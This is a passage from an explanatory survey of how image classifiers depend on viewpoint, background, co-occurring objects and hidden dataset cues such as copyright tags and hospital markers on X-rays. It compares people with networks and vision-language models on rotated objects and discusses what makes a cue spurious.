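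A network could still learn to tolerate the other shifts, because it is trained on randomly cropped versions of each picture. Azulay and Weiss argue that it learns this only for pictures like those in the training set. They measured how closely each test picture resembled its ten nearest neighbours among the training pictures. For the most typical pictures, a shift of one pixel almost never changed the answer. For the least typical ones, such as a dog at a distance among other objects, the answer again changed nearly 30% of the time. Photographers' habits thus affect which pictures a network handles reliably, even when the change is too small to count as a new view.

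Fatima, Jung and Keuper (2025), in *Corner Cases*, tested larger changes in size and position. They found that the objects in ImageNet's test pictures take up about half of the image on average and rarely appear in a corner. They cut out each object, filled the hole with generated background, and pasted the object back at three sizes, either in the centre or in the top right corner. They used the object's own background in half of the pictures and a random one from another picture in the rest. The table gives the accuracy of ConvNeXt-Base, a network that scores 85.9% on the unaltered pictures.

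| Share of the picture that the object fills | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Random background, centre | Random background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One quarter | 79.8% | 76.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| About one seventh | 74.4% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| One sixteenth | 59.6% | 50.1% | 20.2% | 15.0% |

An object's size affects accuracy much more than its position. A smaller hydrant is inevitably somewhat harder to recognise because it has fewer pixels and so less detail. Lost detail cannot explain the difference between the backgrounds, however, since the pasted object is the same in both. In the centre of the picture, a random background lowers accuracy by 12 points when the object fills a quarter of the frame and by 39 points when it fills a sixteenth. A classifier might therefore recognise a hydrant across a road only if the road looks typical.

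The pasted objects were rectangles with visible edges and a little of their original background, so the exact figures may not carry over to real photographs. Four other networks, including ResNet-50, also did worst or nearly worst with the smallest objects on random backgrounds.

### People and models on the same pictures

Some poses might be too hard for anyone, so a classifier's low score means more if people do well on the same pictures. In *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses*, Ollikka, Abbas and colleagues (2025) tested both on pictures of 3D models of 51 kinds of object, shown without a background. They rotated each object to 180 random orientations and gave the pictures to the network Noisy Student EfficientNet-L2. For each object they kept the upright view, one rotated view that the network recognised and, where there was one, a rotated view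 that it got wrong, which made 147 pictures in total.

Twenty-four people in Finland chose between two names for each picture, the correct one and one drawn from EfficientNet's predictions. If EfficientNet had classified an upturned folding chair as a shovel, the choice was between "folding chair" and "shovel". In the timed part, half of the participants saw each picture for 40 milliseconds and the other half for 150 milliseconds. Half a second of flickering coloured noise followed, which interrupts further processing in the brain, and then the two names appeared. In the untimed part, the picture and the names stayed on the screen together until the person answered, which took two seconds on average.

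Ollikka and colleagues gave the same choices to five image-only networks and seven vision-language models, which had also learned from text. The table shows some of the results. It omits EfficientNet because that network was used to help choose the pictures.

| Viewer | Upright objects | Turned objects |
|---|---|---|
| People, no time limit | 98.0% | 98.9% |
| People, 150 milliseconds | 98.0% | 88.4% |
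| People, 40 milliseconds | 90.2% | 69.8% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash (Google) | 100% | 97.7% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 100% | 84.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 94.1% | 62.5% |
| SWAG, the best vision-only network | 100% | 70.1% |
| Average of the five vision-only networks | 99.6% | 67.1% |
| Guessing | 50% | 50% |

With enough time, people found the turned objects no harder than the upright ones. The vision-only networks' scores fell by over 30 points, and this drop is more serious because random guessing would score 50%.

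The networks scored lower on the turned pictures than they would on random poses. Almost half of these pictures were included because EfficientNet had failed on them, and networks tend to fail on the same pictures. The five networks averaged 80% on the turned pictures that EfficientNet had recognised and 54% on the others. According to Ollikka and colleagues, EfficientNet fails on about 14.5% of random poses. If the same share of the turned pictures had been ones it failed on, the networks' average would be about 76% instead of 67%. People would still do better, though by a smaller margin, because they scored close to 100% even on the pictures that EfficientNet had recognised.

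The vision-language models also had an advantage over the vision-only networks because, like the people in the untimed test, they were given the two names and could check each against the picture. A vision-only network scores all 1,000 ImageNet classes once, and the researchers took whichever of the two names had the higher score as its answer.

Gemini's result, which matches that of people, needs more caution. The 3D models came from a public website, so pictures of them may have been in Gemini's training data, and Google has published little about that data. Changing the wording of the question also lowered Gemini's score from 95% to 91% on the pictures that EfficientNet got wrong. Any answer other than the two names counted as wrong, which might explain why Claude 3 Opus scored only 45.8%, below the level of guessing.

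At 40 milliseconds people scored about the same as the networks, but they did not make the same mistakes. Ollikka and colleagues measured this with a statistic called Cohen's kappa:

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the share of pictures on which two viewers are both right or both wrong, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the share expected by chance. Two viewers who are each right 70% of the time would agree on 58% of pictures even if their errors were independent, since $0.7 \times 0.7 + 0.3 \times 0.3 = 0.58$. Kappa measures only the agreement beyond that. Kappa was clearly higher between two networks than between a network and a group of people.

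The individual errors suggest that the networks may rely more than people do on local details and surface patterns, and less on overall shape. All five networks mistook a stretcher for a matchstick, perhaps because its thin legs look like matches, while most people recognised it from its overall shape. Most people mistook a jellyfish for a lampshade, which has a similar outline, but the networks identified it correctly, probably from the pattern on its surface. These are a few examples picked out afterwards, and the researchers say a proper test would vary surface and shape separately.

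It is not clear what people do with the extra time. Ollikka and colleagues suggest that the brain may gather more evidence, or that later stages of vision may send signals back to earlier ones, a process the flickering noise would interrupt. The vision-only networks process each image in a single pass and cannot spend longer on a hard one.

### Views that hide the object

A painting photographed exactly from the side looks like a thin line. Nobody could identify it from that, and adding more such photographs to the training set would hardly help. In *Not all Views are Created Equal*, Michalkiewicz, Bai and colleagues (2024) call these views accidental and try to separate them from views that are merely rare. They looked for viewpoints where a small camera movement causes a large change in a vision encoder's output, then sorted these unstable views into two groups by similarity.

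CLIP correctly named 79% of CO3D objects in stable views, 68% in rare views and 48% in accidental views. The differences were larger for rendered household products, where the right name was among CLIP's first five guesses for 69% of stable views, 43% of rare views and 3% of accidental views.

The groups are rough, because for CLIP the automatic sorting matched a human's judgement of which views were accidental only 69% of the time, and in CO3D the accidental group also included objects blocked by something else. Even so, the results are a reason not to blame every error at an odd angle on dataset bias. Random rotations will produce some accidental views, so a test that uses them will count some errors that no training set could prevent. Ollikka and colleagues' participants were nearly perfect on the same pictures the classifiers saw, which suggests that few of those errors were unavoidable,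 although choosing between two names is much easier than finding the name unaided.

### Models from 2025 and 2026

The newest models in Ollikka and colleagues' test date from 2024. Most later studies of viewing angle address other questions. *Evaluating Foundation Models' 3D Understanding Through Multi-View Correspondence Analysis* (2025) compares vision encoders as the viewpoint becomes more extreme. DINOv3, a 2025 encoder from Meta, did best overall, but in the most extreme views it was among the worst on coat racks and guitar stands. SigLIP 2 got much worse as the views became more extreme.

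Other tests measure whether vision-language models can identify the rotation itself. *RotBench* (2025) tested whether GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro could tell how far a photograph had been rotated. Both models were right at all three angles (90, 180 and 270 degrees) for only 5 of 50 photographs, though both were wrong at all three for only 4. In *Limits of Spatial Imagery Reasoning in Frontier LLM Models* (2026), researchers showed GPT-5.2 two pictures of an object, with the object turned 15 degrees in the second. The only direction it identified correctly was right, and it also answered "right" when the object turned left. In *Rotated, but How Far?* (2026), which uses pictures of products on a turntable, GPT-5.4 beat GPT-4o on most measures but still often misjudged the angle.

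These results are weak evidence of whether the models can name what they see. A person can recognise a fallen chair at a glance and still be unsure whether it has turned by 60 degrees or 90, and the same may be true of a model. A model could also compare two pictures of an unfamiliar object correctly without knowing what it is. To learn whether Gemini's result in 2024 was an early sign of general progress or a product of its training data, someone would have to ask the 2026 models to name new objects in unusual poses, without offering two names to choose from.

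## How much do classifiers rely on what surrounds an object?

A classifier that recognised hydrants only by their own features would give the same answer on a lawn as on a pavement. Fatima and colleagues' experiments with pasted objects suggest that classifiers often change their answer when the background changes, but each pasted rectangle included some of the original background. Cutting the object out along its outline gives a cleaner test.

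### Objects on the wrong background

Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) built such a test, ImageNet-9, in *Noise or Signal*. They sorted ImageNet pictures into nine broad classes, such as dog, fish, insect and vehicle. A program separated each object from its background, and the researchers removed bad cut-outs from the test pictures by hand. They then made several versions of the pictures. One shows the object alone on black. Others show only the background, with the object blacked out or covered by copies of a strip from beside it. The rest show the object on a background from another picture, taken from the object's own class, a random class, or one fixed wrong class, so that every dog, for example, appears on a background from a bird picture.

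Their main measure is the background gap:

$$\text{background gap} = A_{\text{same}} - A_{\text{random}}$$

Here $A_{\text{same}}$ is the accuracy with backgrounds from the object's own class, and $A_{\text{random}}$ is the accuracy with backgrounds from random classes. Both kinds of picture contain a pasted object with rough edges, so subtracting one accuracy from the other should largely cancel the effect of the editing. The table shows results for three ResNet-50 models that differ only in their training.

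| Test pictures | Trained on nine classes, 45,000 pictures | Trained on nine classes, about four times as many | Trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 86.0% | 96.3% | 96.2% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 73.8% | 89.9% | 82.3% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 53.6% | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Background gap, in points | 20.2 | 14.3 | 6.0 |
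| Background only (object covered by a strip) | 40.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |

The model trained on all of ImageNet is 20 points less accurate on pictures with random backgrounds than on the unaltered pictures. It already loses 14 of those points when the new background comes from the right class, which shows that most of the drop is an effect of cutting and pasting.

It is not clear why this model has the smallest gap. Xiao and colleagues tested two explanations. Dividing the nine classes more finely narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and in a separate test, adding more pictures of the same classes barely changed it. They also suggest, but did not test, that pictures of other classes may help. This would fit Torralba and Efros's point about boats, because a model also trained on many pictures of water without fish should be less likely to treat water as a sign of fish.

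Backgrounds carry a good deal of information. When Xiao and colleagues trained new networks on backgrounds alone, the networks classified roughly 40 to 50% of unaltered pictures correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. A little of the information may come from the hole where the object was, since the hole's size is a clue to what filled it. A network trained only on objects without backgrounds classified about 23% of the background-only pictures correctly.

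In the study's most quoted result, 87.5% of objects had at least one background that made a nine-class model name the background's class instead of the object's. This is a worst case, because each object could be tried on up to 3,600 backgrounds from other classes (450 per class), and one error was enough to count. The most misleading insect background made the model label 52% of non-insect objects as insects, but few backgrounds were nearly as effective. The 87.5% figure is relevant when someone might choose a background to fool the model. For accidental mismatches, the accuracy of about 76% on random backgrounds is a better guide.

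Xiao and colleagues also estimate that the model in the first column needs the background to classify about 35% of pictures correctly, because it gets them right when they are unaltered but wrong when the object is on a random background. This estimate is probably too high, since pasting alone lowered the model's accuracy by 12 points. By contrast, the original background caused errors in only about 3% of unaltered pictures. On photographs like those the model was trained on, the background nearly always helps or makes no difference, so ordinary training does little to reduce the model's reliance on it.

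### How better models can use backgrounds more and still resist them

Among models trained on all of ImageNet, the more accurate ones were generally better at naming the class from the background alone. They were also less easily misled by a wrong background. A small network that gets 68% of ImageNet's test pictures right scored 15.7% on backgrounds alone and had a gap of 13.6 points. The most accurate of the five models that Xiao and colleagues compared in detail, at 80%, scored 20.6% with a gap of 7.8. (The models in between do not line up perfectly.)

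These findings sound contradictory, but the two tests measure different things. A background-only picture offers no other evidence. A pasted picture sets the object against the background, and the result depends on which is stronger. Suppose that dogs and fish are equally common, and that within each class the look of the object, $o$, is independent of the background, $b$. Then the evidence combines by multiplication:

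$$\frac{p(\text{dog}\mid o,b)}{p(\text{fish}\mid o,b)} = \frac{p(o\mid \text{dog})}{p(o\mid \text{fish})}\times\frac{p(b\mid \text{dog})}{p(b\mid \text{fish})}$$

A dog pasted into an underwater scene gives a classifier conflicting evidence. For a weak model, the object might favor "dog" by 2 to 1 and the water might favor "fish" by 3 to 1. Multiplying these odds gives 3 to 2 for "fish", so the model labels the image incorrectly. For a better model, the object might favor "dog" by 20 to 1 and the water might favor "fish" by 5 to 1, which gives 4 to 1 for "dog". The better model has learned more about water and would score higher on backgrounds alone, yet it labels this image correctly. Real networks needn't combine evidence in exactly this way, but the example shows that a high score on backgrounds alone is weak evidence that a model will fail on objects in unusual settings.

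### Cows on beaches and cameras in the desert

Pasted pictures are artificial, but classifiers can also be tested on photographs of animals that really are somewhere unexpected. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) opens with three photographs of cows, labelled by a commercial recognition service. For a cow in an Alpine pasture, the service returned "cow" with 99% confidence. For two pictures of cows by the sea, its top five labels were words like "water" and "beach". Neither list included "cow", though one included "mammal". The three photographs are only an illustration, and there are no camels in the paper, although later writers often cite it for a classifier that confuses cows with camels because of grass and sand.

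One experiment used camera traps, which biologists leave in the wild to take a picture when something warm or moving passes. Nobody composes these pictures, so they don't reflect a photographer's habits, but they are biased in another way. Each camera always photographs the same patch of ground, and each site has its own mix of species. If most of the bobcats in the training pictures walked past one particular rock, a classifier can learn to predict "bobcat" from the rock.

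Beery and colleagues used 57,868 pictures from 20 sites in the American Southwest, covering 15 classes of animal. They trained Inception-v3 on pictures from ten sites, then tested it on pictures taken at the same sites on other days and on pictures from nine new sites in the same region. The error rate was 19% at the familiar sites and 41% at the new ones. The species mix was similar overall in the two test sets, so a difference in species probably does not explain the higher error rate.

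The background explains only part of the extra error at new sites. When the researchers trained and tested on crops that contained little more than the animal, the error rates fell to 8% at familiar sites and 20% at new ones. This reduced the gap from 22 points to about 11, but the error rate at new sites was still more than double. New sites also bring new cameras, lighting and distances, and some of the mistakes look more like the pose problem. For example, the network mistook a bobcat in an unfamiliar pose for a raccoon, with 84% confidence. Cropping also enlarges the animal, so removing the background does not account for all of the improvement.

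Training on more pictures from the same places improved accuracy at new sites only slightly. On the crops, it was 80.6% with a quarter of the training pictures, 83.0% with half and 83.4% with all of them. Finding an animal carried over to new sites much better than naming it did. A network that only had to draw a box around each animal scored about 77 out of 100 at familiar sites and 71 at new ones.

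This suggests splitting the task in two, as Beery, Morris and Yang (2019) proposed in *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review*. A general detector finds the animals in any region, and a classifier trained on a smaller set of local pictures identifies the species. They report that accuracy can collapse when a classifier is moved to a new region, partly because the backgrounds are new and partly because some species are missing from its training data. Changing how a model treats backgrounds would not fix the second cause. The problem is still open, and *WildIng* (2026), which proposes a model for recognising wildlife across regions, uses the 2018 pictures as one of its two test sets.

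### Objects that usually appear together

Other objects in the scene can mislead a classifier as much as the scenery does. When Shetty and colleagues erased objects from one photograph, the keyboard classifier's score was lower without the monitors (1.99) than without the keyboard itself (4.67). The overall failure rate in their test was 34%. This measure is strict, because a picture fails if erasing any one neighbouring object leaves a lower score than erasing the target object does, so crowded pictures have more chances to fail. Using the average over all neighbours instead gives a failure rate of 24%.

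Some classes did far worse, such as computer mice, whose classifier failed the test in 95% of pictures. Yet it did very well on ordinary photographs, with an average precision of 0.88 out of 1. Both results make sense if it mainly detects desks with keyboards, where mice are usually found. A mouse is also tiny in a picture 256 pixels wide, so the keyboard may be easier to see.

Shetty and colleagues also tested a network that labels every pixel of a street scene. Erasing a car noticeably changed how well the network marked the road in 21% of pictures and the pavement in 22%. In unedited photographs, the overlap between the marked and the true pavement, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged 0.67 with cars present and 0.40 without. Streets without cars may be harder to label for other reasons, but those reasons would not easily explain the effect of erasing cars. The network had apparently learned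 to tell road from pavement partly by which one had cars on it.

Moayeri, Singla and Feizi (2022), in *Hard ImageNet*, looked for the ImageNet classes where classifiers rely most on what surrounds the object. An earlier project had examined, for each class, the five internal features that contributed most to one network's score. In 15 classes, all five features responded to something other than the object. These classes include skis, sunglasses, hockey pucks, snorkels, seat belts, balance beams and the space bar of a keyboard. They were chosen as extreme cases, so they are weak evidence about the typical class.

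Workers outlined the objects in these pictures so that the researchers could remove them. ResNet-50, with its last layer retrained to choose among the 15 classes, got 94% of the intact pictures right. When a grey box covered the object, ResNet-50 still gave the original label 69% of the time, compared with 7% for random guessing. DeiT, a network of similar size but different design, fell from 97% to 80%.

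This result doesn't necessarily show a flaw in the models, because with the object gone none of the 15 labels is correct, and a person shown a swimmer with a grey box on their head might well say "swimming cap" too. Two other results are stronger evidence that the models rely too much on the surroundings. DeiT named the missing object more than half the time even when it had all 1,000 ImageNet classes to choose from. When the researchers left the object in place and added random noise to part of the picture, noise in the background often disrupted classification more than noise on the object. A model that relied mainly on the puck should have been affected little by noise on the ice.

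This is unusual. In *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity to Foregrounds*, Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022) ran a similar noise test on ten everyday classes, such as cars, dogs and frogs, and found that noise on the object usually hurt accuracy more than noise on the background. Ships and birds were often exceptions, apparently because models rely on water and branches to recognize them.

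The 15 hard classes differ from the everyday ones mainly in that their objects tend to be small and off-centre. ImageNet models are normally given only the middle of a picture, and this cropping sometimes removes the object altogether. If it removed the puck from a training picture labelled "hockey puck", the model could only learn the label from the rink. Fatima and colleagues similarly found that smaller and less central objects in ImageNet tend to have stronger cues in the background.

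*Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) collected real photographs that contain a class's typical companion but not the object, and found that the companion strongly influenced every tested model trained only on the common version of ImageNet. Newer models that answer in words vary considerably in how much they rely on such cues. In photographs of American alligators, Hosseini and colleagues found that the most helpful cue, such as water or lily pads, made a difference of 25 points for Llama-3.2, 17 for GPT-4o mini and 4 for Qwen2-VL. For each model, they picked the cue with the largest effect out of 32 candidates and compared only 50 pictures at each end of the range, so luck has probably inflated all three numbers.

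### When context is good evidence

These results don't prove that a classifier *should* ignore context, which people use all the time. *The role of contextual materials in object recognition*, a psychology paper, uses the fire hydrant as an example. In early experiments with line drawings, people detected an object that fit the scene, such as a hydrant on a street, faster and more accurately than one that didn't, such as a sofa on a street. Critics objected that seeing a street may make people more likely to report a hydrant, whether or not there is one. Llama-3.2's false alarms on empty streets look like the same bias. Markov and Võ (2025), in *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, note that the early effect was also difficult to replicate.

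Later experiments found the same effect when people had to name the object themselves, which makes it harder to succeed by guessing from the scene. In *The influence of scene context on object recognition*, Munneke, Brentari and Peelen (2013) confirmed that people name objects better in fitting scenes, for instance a sandcastle on a beach rather than on a football field. They also showed that this isn't just because fitting scenes share shapes or simple visual features with the object.

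Context may matter most when the object is hard to see. Xiao and colleagues say that a background may be necessary when the object is blurry or distorted, citing Antonio Torralba's 2003 work on contextual priming, the use of a scene to predict which objects it is likely to contain. Context also seems to help more when an object is seen from an odd angle. In *Viewpoint dependence and scene context effects generalize to depth rotated three-dimensional objects* (2023), Kallmayer, Võ and Draschkow showed 32 people a word, then an object pasted on a scene, and asked whether the object matched the word. Objects tipped by 120 degrees were harder to recognise than upright ones, but the difference was smaller when the scene fitted the object. However, the researchers analysed only the 120 of 156 trials in which the word matched the object, so in a fitting scene, someone could have answered "match"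 correctly because the scene went with the word.

If people lean on context mainly when the object is unclear, a classifier could do the same. Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *When Pigs Fly*, built one that makes two predictions, $y_t$ from the object alone and $y_{t,c}$ from the object and its context together. It also estimates how confident it is in the first, as a number $p$ between 0 and 1, and combines them:

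$$y = p\,y_t + (1-p)\,y_{t,c}$$

When $p$ is close to 1, the model relies almost entirely on the object and hardly uses the context. To test this, the researchers used a simulated home in which they could lift a mug 25 centimetres into the air, put a microwave in the bathroom or enlarge an object up to four times. In each experiment, 400 online participants also named the objects after seeing each picture for a fifth of a second. The model reached human-level performance and recognised misplaced objects better than earlier models did.

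The weak point of this design is $p$, because the model learns when to be confident from ordinary photographs, and a classifier can be confidently wrong in places absent from its training data, as with the bobcat misclassified as a raccoon. The model is also given a box around the object to be named, so it isn't tested on separating the object from its context.

Whether a cue is worth using depends on how often it holds where the classifier works, and on what the errors cost when it does not. Suppose that a share $q$ of hydrants stand in unusual places. Using the pavement lowers the error rate by $g$ on ordinary streets and raises it by $h$ elsewhere, and an error in an unusual place costs $c$ times as much as one on a street. The pavement is worth using if

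$$(1-q)\,g > q\,c\,h$$

If using the street background as a cue prevents 2 errors per 100 hydrants on streets and adds 20 per 100 elsewhere, and all errors are equally serious, the cue helps overall as long as fewer than about 1 hydrant in 11 is somewhere unusual. If an error in an unusual place is ten times as serious, the limit falls to about 1 in 100. Average accuracy on a test set weights all errors equally ($c = 1$), and the share of hydrants in unusual places ($q$) depends on the photographers' habits, so a cue that raises average accuracy can still do harm in use.

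Shetty and colleagues give the example of a flowerpot, which the pixel-labelling network often labels as a rubbish bin when the plant is missing. They consider this mistake reasonable and harmless, because the two objects look alike. Their other example, confusing the road with the pavement whenever there are no cars, could be catastrophic in a self-driving car. Empty streets may be rare in the training pictures, but the car will certainly encounter them.

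Xiao and colleagues' figures suggest that a classifier would lose roughly two percentage points of accuracy by giving up the background. A network trained on objects pasted onto random backgrounds, which teach it nothing about the class, got 73.2% of unaltered pictures right, compared with 86.0% for one trained normally. Most of that loss comes from training on pasted pictures, because a network trained on objects with *same-class* backgrounds, which it was free to use, scored only 75.0%, 1.8 points more than with random backgrounds. Most ImageNet pictures show the object clearly, so the background may well help more when the object is hard to see, such as a blurred animal at night.

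### What makes a cue "spurious"?

Researchers agree that models should not rely on spurious cues, but they disagree about which cues are spurious. *The Clever Hans Mirage* (2024) explains that in statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is a coincidence or if a third factor causes both variables. Bell and Wang point out in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (2024) that such a correlation can still be useful. For example, nights are brighter when the tidal range is large, because both depend on the phase of the moon, so someone without a tide table could make decent predictions of the tidal range from the brightness.

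Pavements and hydrants are a similar case. Neither causes the other, and both are there because someone built a street.

Bell and Wang read 287 machine-learning papers to see what researchers mean by "spurious". Hardly any used the word in its statistical sense. The percentages of papers giving each reason for calling a correlation spurious add up to more than 100% because a paper could give more than one.

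| Why the cue counts as spurious | Share of papers |
|---|---|
| It does not hold on new data | 44% |
| It is irrelevant to the task | 36% |
| Using it does harm | 28% |
| A person would not use it | 18% |
| It is not causal | 4% |

These reasons can lead to different conclusions about the same cue. For example, pavement is irrelevant to what a hydrant is, but it works as a cue in many cities, and people use it too.

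Research on image classification usually calls a feature spurious if it is irrelevant to the label. In *Salient ImageNet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) count a feature as spurious if it tends to appear with the object but isn't part of it. By that definition, fingers are spurious for plasters, and food is spurious for plates. Adding a little noise to the fingers lowered ResNet-50's accuracy on plasters by 42 points. The definition is easy to apply, but Bell and Wang object that it depends on the list of labels. ImageNet has a class for the tench, a fish that is held by an angler in many of its pictures. The angler is irrelevant only because the label is "tench", and would be the main subject in a description of the whole scene.

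Whether a cue holds on new data depends on which data are used. No cue holds everywhere, so requiring this would make every cue spurious. Researchers often refer to "natural" shifts or "real-world" conditions without saying whether they mean the next city or another continent, and a pavement might be a reliable cue only in the first.

Human-likeness also has problems as a standard for classifiers. Psychologists have studied mostly Western participants, and some findings about vision do not carry over to other societies. Developers of medical systems often want a model that outperforms doctors, and it may do so by using cues that doctors overlook.

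A reliable cue can also do harm. Online abuse often targets minorities, so comments containing the word "gay" are more likely to be abusive, and a filter that relies on this will delete innocent comments by gay people. Conversely, researchers often treat gender as a spurious cue for blond hair, because 95% of the blond people in a popular set of celebrity photographs are women, but Bell and Wang doubt that a model that uses this cue does much harm.

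They conclude that spuriousness "is in the eye of the beholder". That fairly describes how researchers use the word, but it goes too far if it means that there is nothing to find out. People have to choose what a classifier is for and which errors matter most. Once they have chosen, whether pavements predict hydrants well enough where the classifier will be used is a factual question.

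## Which cues do people fail to notice?

Some cues are easy to notice by looking through a few hundred images, such as the pavement in photographs of hydrants. Classifiers can also use cues that are too faint for people to see, or that are in a corner of the image where nobody looks. Developers don't notice these cues, so they don't collect counterexamples for them.

### The copyright tag on the horses

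PASCAL VOC 2007 is a benchmark of 9,963 photographs from Flickr, with labels for 20 kinds of object. About a fifth of its horse pictures have a copyright tag near the bottom, often on the left. According to *Towards Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the organisers and participants of the PASCAL competition overlooked the tags for many years.

Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019) describe how the tags were found in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*. They compared two classifiers trained on PASCAL. One was a Fisher vector classifier, an older design that measures the texture of small patches and summarises them separately for different areas of the picture. The other was a deep network already trained on ImageNet. For each prediction, they computed a relevance map, a kind of saliency map that divides the classifier's score among the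 pixels. On one horse picture, the deep network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the Fisher vector classifier's map highlighted the corner with the tag.

The researchers then removed the tag from a horse picture, and the Fisher vector classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the classifier labelled it a horse. Removing the tag made almost no difference to the deep network's output.

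The ordinary test hadn't revealed the classifier's reliance on tags, because some test pictures had tags too. The Fisher vector classifier's average precision on horses was 80 out of 100, close to the deep network's 82, although it was well behind across all 20 classes (60 against 72). Only individual pictures were edited, so the edits don't show how far the horse score would fall without any tags. It probably wouldn't collapse, since four in five horse pictures have no tag. But when a program sorted the relevance maps into groups, one group showed that the classifier also relied on the hurdles at riding competitions.

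Researchers call this kind of failure a "Clever Hans" effect, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic around 1900 but was responding to its master's body language.

The deep network also used a hidden cue. Its input had to be square, so the researchers had extended the pictures by repeating the pixels at their edges. Around aeroplanes the added strips were mostly plain blue, and the network used them to recognise aeroplanes. The researchers had looked through relevance maps for all 20 classes without noticing this, and found it only when the program grouped the maps. Deep networks can learn the horse tag as well. In *Explainable Deep One-Class Classification* (2020), a deep network that had learned to tell PASCAL's horse pictures from ImageNet's pictures responded strongly to the tags, and also to bars and fences. *Disentangled Explanations of Neural Network Predictions by Finding Relevant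 Subspaces* (2022) describes similar marks in ImageNet, such as the Chinese characters printed across many pictures of cartons.

### Marks that identify a hospital

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) built the pneumonia detector that The Gradient's essay describes. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, they trained it on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the National Institutes of Health (NIH). At Mount Sinai, 34% of the X-rays had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the NIH. (Looser labelling at Mount Sinai may explain some of the difference.)

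The detector's AUC is the chance that it gives a random X-ray with pneumonia a higher score than a random one without. Guessing gives 0.5. The AUC was 0.931 on new X-rays from the two hospitals whose images it was trained on, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third source, in Indiana.

The main problem is that the AUC of 0.931 was too high, rather than that the detector fails in a new place. Ranking the X-rays by hospital alone, without looking at the lungs, gives an AUC of 0.861. When Zech and colleagues tested the detector separately on each hospital it was trained on, so that knowing the hospital was no help, its AUC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. It did about as well in Indiana, which was new to it.

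A second experiment is better evidence that the cue makes a detector worse. The researchers trained five new detectors on equally large sets of X-rays, half from each hospital. They kept the overall rate of pneumonia at 5% but varied the share of cases that came from each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at the NIH | AUC at these two hospitals | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
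| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly a patient's hospital predicted pneumonia, the better the detector did at the hospitals it was trained on. Indiana had only 39 cases of pneumonia, so each of its figures is uncertain by almost 0.1 either way, but all four detectors trained on hospitals with unequal pneumonia rates did worse there than the one trained on equal rates.

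To find out how a detector could tell the hospitals apart, Zech and colleagues trained another network to name the hospital. It was right for over 99.9% of the X-rays from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Maps of the regions that influenced its answers highlighted the metal token that marks left or right, but covering the token would not have hidden the hospital. When the researchers divided NIH X-rays into 49 regions, an average of 36 regions per image were each enough for the network to identify the NIH with at least 95% confidence. They suspect that differences in scanning, processing or compression leave traces all over the image.

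Training and using a detector at a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. A network could also tell whether a portable X-ray at Mount Sinai came from a ward or from the emergency department, and it made no errors on 6,254 test images. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and one kind of machine stored its images with black and white reversed. Pneumonia was more common on the wards (41% against 33%). The researchers noticed the reversal only when they looked through the images afterwards.

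Written notes on X-rays can have the same effect. Kauffmann, Dippel and colleagues (2024), in *The Clever Hans Effect in Unsupervised Learning*, trained a COVID-19 classifier using a vision encoder for medical images. The X-rays without COVID-19 came mostly from an old NIH collection, and those with COVID-19 from a newer, more varied one. The classifier was 88.6% accurate overall and got every NIH image right, but in the newer collection it reported COVID-19 in 40% of the patients who did not have it. A relevance method showed that the encoder treated two X-rays as similar partly because both had text on them.

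### Blank patches and average colours

Tokens and tags are easy to see once someone points them out, but other cues are spread so thinly across an image that people miss them even when they look closely.

Model and Shamir (2015), in *Comparison of dataset bias in object recognition benchmarks*, cut a 20-by-20-pixel square from the centre of each picture in nine benchmarks. The squares were too small for a person to recognise the object, and some looked blank. A classifier trained on them did better than chance on every benchmark. Its accuracy was 7.6% on PASCAL (5.3% by chance), 0.69% on a selection of ImageNet classes (0.15% by chance) and 70.6% on COIL-100, a set of laboratory photographs (1% by chance).

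The COIL-100 result is weaker evidence of bias than it appears, because each class is a single object photographed from many angles, and a patch of its surface may be enough to identify it. NEC Animals, another laboratory set, gives stronger evidence because its pictures include a standard background. The classifier was given squares from the bottom right corner, which contained only background, and still named the object correctly 33.7% of the time, compared with 1.7% for guessing. Perhaps the lighting changed slightly between objects, much as the bubbles changed from day to day in Dietterich's insect photographs.

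Squares from the centre could still contain real information about an object, such as a car's shiny paint. Model and Shamir checked this by training classifiers on squares from one dataset to tell cars from animals, then testing them on squares from another. The classifiers were 63 to 73% accurate within a dataset but only 48 to 52% accurate across datasets, which is no better than guessing. They had therefore mostly learned something peculiar to each dataset.

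PASCAL was the least biased of the nine benchmarks by this test. But the test used a square from the centre of each picture, which would not include PASCAL's horse tags.

Colour can also be informative on its own. In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets* (2023), Meister, Zhao and colleagues reduced each photograph of a person to three numbers, its average red, green and blue. A simple classifier used these to predict whether annotators had perceived the person as male or female. Its AUC was 0.58 on COCO and 0.59 on OpenImages, another large set of photographs. This is probably because many pictures of people labelled male show grassy sports fields, while many of those labelled female are close-ups, generally of people with lighter skin.

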